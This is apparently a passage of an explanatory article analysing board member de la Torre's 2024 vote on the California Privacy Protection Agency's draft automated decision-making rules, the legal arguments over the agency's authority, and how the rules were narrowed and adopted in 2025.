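| California's March 2024 draft | Notice, access, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Notice, access, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| California's adopted rules | No ADMT duties if the officer's involvement meets the test | Notice, access, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |

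The adopted rules dropped "substantially facilitate" and cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, the officer must know how to interpret the score, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

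This drew the line largely where Mactaggart had asked. But the first officer's applicants now have weaker rights under California's ADMT rules than under Colorado's, which would at least entitle them to an explanation if the lender refused their opt-out. De la Torre and Le had agreed that Californians should not have weaker rights than people in Colorado. Workers do better in California, because its rules cover decisions about jobs and pay, while Colorado's privacy law does not protect employees.

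## Did she think the agency had authority to regulate AI?

De la Torre thought the agency had some authority over automated decisions and AI, but not enough to fix everything people asked it to. On 8 March 2024 she argued against advancing the draft rules on risk assessments and automated decision-making technology because Mactaggart, who had written Proposition 24, believed they went beyond what the law allowed, and because she expected a lawsuit. She did not name any provision she herself considered unlawful. The board voted three to two to advance the draft, and the dispute over the agency's authority continued after she left.

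She clearly did not think AI was outside the agency's authority. A few months earlier she had told Mitchell that her subcommittee's draft was designed to ensure the responsible use of both ADMT and AI. In the same interview she said that regulating AI properly would also require other areas of law, such as intellectual property and product liability, so on her view a privacy agency could do only part of the job.

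### Her case on 8 March

In the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the meeting, she makes the same case several times in slightly different words. Put in order, it runs:

1. Mactaggart "literally wrote the law" and thought the draft was out of scope, so his opinion carried more weight with her than anyone else's.
2. Commenters had told the board the same thing every time it discussed the rules. She remembered at least three law firms among them, though she allowed that she might be exaggerating.
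3. Someone would probably sue, and Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, was likely to be involved in the case.
4. The agency would find it very hard to defend rules that did not have all five votes, including his.
5. The governor's office took an interest in AI and had not commented on the text. It might approve, or it might want a complete redraft.

She therefore proposed waiting two months while a subcommittee that included Mactaggart worked through the question of scope with staff and sought the governor's views. She suggested Worthe as the other member because she thought he had a connection to the governor's office. When that persuaded no one, she offered to let the updates to the agency's existing rules go ahead at once and hold back only the disputed part.

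Mactaggart based his own argument on the statute's instruction about risk assessments, which concerns processing that poses a significant risk to people's privacy or security. He thought the draft defined ADMT so broadly that every covered business would have to do an assessment, whether or not its software endangered anyone's privacy. Le answered that an inaccurate or biased decision based on his data itself harmed his privacy. Mactaggart agreed that society should be fairer but said they were "talking about privacy."

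Business groups had a more specific complaint about the draft's treatment of advertising. Daylami, of the California Chamber of Commerce, said voters had in mind only advertising based on tracking people across different businesses. The draft also covered companies that used their own data to advertise to their own customers.

De la Torre weakened her third step when she said the rules would probably end up in court "whether we tailor them better or not." If so, two more months could improve the agency's chances of winning a lawsuit but could not prevent one.

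### The governor's order

Governor Newsom signed an executive order on generative AI in September 2023. Laird regularly forwarded public comments to the board, and in one of them the commenter said the draft conflicted with that order. Edwin Lombard, who spoke at the meeting for several African American chambers of commerce, said the chambers had made the same complaint in a December letter.

De la Torre asked what analysis staff had done. Laird said they had compared the two texts and that he saw no inconsistency, but she wanted something more concrete. Le, who had worked with the governor's office on carrying out the order, said it mostly told state agencies how to use generative AI, while the draft regulated private businesses, so the two did not directly conflict. He accepted that the order called for protecting innovation, and he wanted public comment on whether an opt-out from AI training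 would harm it.

De la Torre then said she had not read the order, so she argued by analogy from President Biden's order on AI, which she had read. She said a president or governor can give such orders only to the government, but the orders show what that administration would want from a wider law.

She also pressed staff on whether the governor's office had seen the draft. Soltani described conversations with that office and with the agencies carrying out the order. Laird said staff had briefed the governor's office on the new version and had received no comments. He promised Worthe he would try again, but said he could not make the office reply.

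This was a weak legal argument, because an executive order cannot limit a power that voters granted by statute, and she did not know what the order said. It was better as a political forecast, since Newsom did object to the rules in 2025, after the agency had worked on them for another year.

### The replies and the vote

Mactaggart turned down the special status de la Torre offered him, saying "I don't think I'm that special." Le said all their votes were equal, and warned that if the board changed the scope to win Mactaggart's vote, it might lose Le's. De la Torre agreed that the votes were equal but did not think the board could ignore that one member had drafted the law.

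Le also told the board, in case a court ever read the transcript, that he believed the draft was within the statute. He added that many of the organisations saying otherwise had a vested interest. Laird agreed.

Shaikh gave a textual reason for reading California's law more broadly than Colorado's. The CCPA's instruction on ADMT includes profiling and, unlike Colorado's law, does not necessarily limit it to profiling with legal or similarly significant effects.

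Urban based her answer on the law's purpose. She said the law centres on personal information, which does no harm until someone uses it. If businesses were using that information to decide who got a job or a loan, she thought the agency had to be able to regulate those decisions. She still called both Mactaggart's and Le's positions reasonable.

Worthe was less interested in who was right than in getting outside comment. Two experts on the board had read the same words and disagreed, and he did not think another two months of debate would change that. He thought the vote that mattered was the one to adopt the rules, and he hoped it would be 5–0.

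Urban also had a practical objection to the subcommittee. California's open-meetings law stopped members from settling the text among themselves in private, but each could talk to staff individually. She feared a subcommittee would take that opportunity away from the members who weren't on it. Mactaggart said he had spoken to nobody since December and would now make appointments. So Mactaggart and staff could already have had a detailed conversation about scope, which was part of what de la Torre wanted.

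At Mactaggart's suggestion, the board voted separately on the updates to its existing rules, which it advanced 5–0. The roll call on risk assessments and ADMT was:

| Member | Vote |
|---|---|
| De la Torre | No |
| Le | Aye |
| Mactaggart | No |
| Worthe | Aye |
| Urban | Aye |

### Caution, or a finding that the draft was illegal?

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog reported that de la Torre voted no because the rules went beyond the board's authority. In the sentence the group quoted, however, she said only that if the agency went beyond its delegated authority, it would face long litigation and could lose the rules.

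Her conduct before the vote also points to caution. The clerk called the roll alphabetically, so she would have to vote first. She asked her colleagues to say beforehand which way they were leaning because her own vote depended on it. Once Mactaggart said he would vote no, she said she was inclined to do the same "given what I just heard." She would have had little reason to ask if she had already decided that the draft was illegal.

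Her closing statement comes closest to a legal conclusion. She said she was voting no because she knew that the agency's delegated authority "is limited" and could not address everything the public had raised. But the speakers she was answering had asked for more than the draft contained, so the agency could lack the power to protect artists from generative AI, for example, and still have the power to make a landlord explain a tenant's score.

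Most likely, she had real doubts about the draft's legality, relied on Mactaggart to judge it, and thought three votes were too little support for a court fight. She wanted the agency to succeed with a modest set of rules and then ask the legislature for wider powers. That is a respectable strategy, and it makes sense even if the draft was lawful.

### How much a drafter's opinion counts in court

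California courts give a drafter's opinion far less weight than she did. In *Taxpayers to Limit Campaign Spending v. Fair Political Practices Commission* (1990), the state's Supreme Court said the opinion of an initiative's drafters was not relevant, because voters might never have known of it. The court repeated this in *Robert L. v. Superior Court* (2003). Judges start with the measure's text and, if it is ambiguous, turn to material presented to voters, such as the official ballot pamphlet.

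Le's and Laird's assurances would not have settled the question either. Under *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), judges first decide for themselves whether a rule falls within the power the law has delegated to the agency. If it does, they give the agency wide latitude.

Neither question depends on the size of the board's majority, since even a unanimous board can adopt an invalid rule. A split would still have been awkward for the agency, because its opponents could have quoted the law's author against it, and his old campaign group might have joined them. Her fourth step is therefore sensible advice about advocacy but a weak legal point.

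She had good reason to expect litigation. The California Chamber of Commerce had already sued the agency over the timing of its earlier rules, and in June 2023 a trial judge postponed their enforcement. An appeals court reversed that decision on 9 February 2024, a month before the meeting, because it found no explicit language in the law requiring the delay. The agency won that case without needing anyone's recollection of what the drafters had meant.

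The statute's text seems to support some parts of the March draft better than others. Its instruction on access and opt-out rights covers a business's "use" of ADMT and does not say that the technology must act alone. That favours Le's position on the loan officer who relies heavily on a score. The statute also defines profiling to include predictions about people's preferences and interests, which gives the agency a contestable answer to Daylami on advertising.

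The opt-out from AI training is harder to defend, because training a model does not yet mean using it on anyone. The instruction on risk assessments is broader, since it covers the processing of personal information, not only the use of ADMT. The agency therefore had a stronger case for requiring a risk assessment before training than for giving everyone a right to opt out, and the adopted rules roughly follow that distinction.

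De la Torre also warned that the agency might lose "the delegation that was given to us by voters," but she did not explain how. A court that found the rules too broad would normally strike them down and leave the delegation in place, so the agency could write narrower ones. Lawmakers could have been a greater danger to the delegation, although they can amend Proposition 24 by statute only in ways that further its purpose.

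### The dispute after she left

The text took another eight months to reach formal rulemaking, even without her two-month delay. On 8 November 2024 Mactaggart cast the only vote against starting it, still arguing that the rules went further than the CCPA intended. De la Torre's successor, Liebert, voted with the majority. By then the agency had estimated that the whole package would cost businesses $3.5 billion directly. Some members were already signalling that they wanted looser rules, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*.

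The formal comment period drew 630 comments totaling 1,664 pages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025). When the board discussed them on 4 April 2025, one member said commenters had warned that the agency would be sued for overstepping its authority. Mactaggart urged a pause, according to the Daily Journal's *California Privacy Board warned of lawsuits over ADMT rules* (2025). Some members suggested deleting the automated-decision rules altogether, according to the CalMatters opinion piece *California's battle over data privacy and algorithm protections reaches a crossroads*.

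LAist reported that lawmakers and Newsom had joined business groups in saying that the rules would be costly, might stifle innovation and would usurp the legislature's authority. The last complaint resembles de la Torre's question about whether Proposition 24 gave the agency enough power, but it is also about who should decide AI policy while elected lawmakers are working on their own bills.

The board retreated, voting 5–0 on 1 May to publish a narrower draft. As WSGR noted, the new draft removed the ADMT duties for training, behavioural advertising and the profiling of workers, students and people in public places. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence.

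De la Torre had been gone for more than a year, and nothing ties these changes to her vote. More direct explanations include the cost estimate, the comments, the governor and Mactaggart's persistence. The board's membership had also changed. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) for 1 May lists Brandie Nonnecke in place of Le, the strongest defender of the broad draft.

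De la Torre had wanted the agency to have a unanimous board, including Mactaggart, before going to court, and it got one when the board adopted the rules 5–0 on 24 July 2025. The result also supported Worthe's point that an early 3–2 split need not last until the final vote.

Privacy advocates thought the agency had given up powers it had. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, blamed intense lobbying by large technology companies and others. EPIC (2025) described the early drafts as quite protective and the final rules as weak. Davisson (2025), testifying for EPIC on the day of the vote, told the board it was "dropping the ball" on automated decisions, cybersecurity and risk assessments. Consumer Watchdog answered the scope argument by quoting the statute's instruction on ADMT, which it read as granting broad authority.

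The Chamber of Commerce was unhappy as well. CalChamber (2025) said even the narrower rules would do significant harm to the state's economy.

None of this settles the legal question, since an agency may choose not to use all its power in order to save money, avoid a lawsuit or keep the governor's support. When the Office of Administrative Law reviewed the rules, it had to consider whether the agency had authority to make them, and it approved them on 23 September 2025, as DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025) reported. But anyone affected can still ask a court to strike down a rule, and under California's Administrative Procedure Act the court cannot consider the office's approval.

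### What she has written since

De la Torre discussed her vote in an interview with the Cybersecurity Law Report after she left. Her other public writing on the rules is mostly guidance for Squire Patton Boggs clients, written with colleagues. Such guidance tells businesses what to expect and is weak evidence of what its authors think the law should be.

Even so, the first of these posts, Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024), returned to her old worry. Days after the November vote, she and her colleagues Alan Friel and Elizabeth Spencer Berthiaume wrote that litigation over the scope of the rules was "possible and even probable", depending on the final text. They attributed the claim that the rules exceeded the CCPA to Mactaggart and the commenters, and did not adopt it themselves. She had taken much the same position in March.

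She also gave a webinar with Friel. The slides, *Privacy Rulemaking and Enforcement* (Friel and de la Torre, 2025), are dated October 2025 but describe the rules as they stood before the board narrowed them. They list statutory authority first among the things the Office of Administrative Law checks, without predicting how the office would rule on the agency's package.

Later posts moved on to compliance. In February 2025, the National Law Review's *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, a guide that also appears on her author page, said that no other state regulated profiling as robustly as California proposed to. It expressed hope that final rules would arrive by the summer and advised businesses to start preparing.

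By December the rules were final. In Squire Patton Boggs' *2025 State Privacy Roundup* (2025), she and Friel called them "sweeping" but did not question the agency's authority to make them. They told businesses to expect active enforcement around ADMT and "AI-driven systems", and noted that a new law would let the state's privacy enforcers keep most of the fines they collected.
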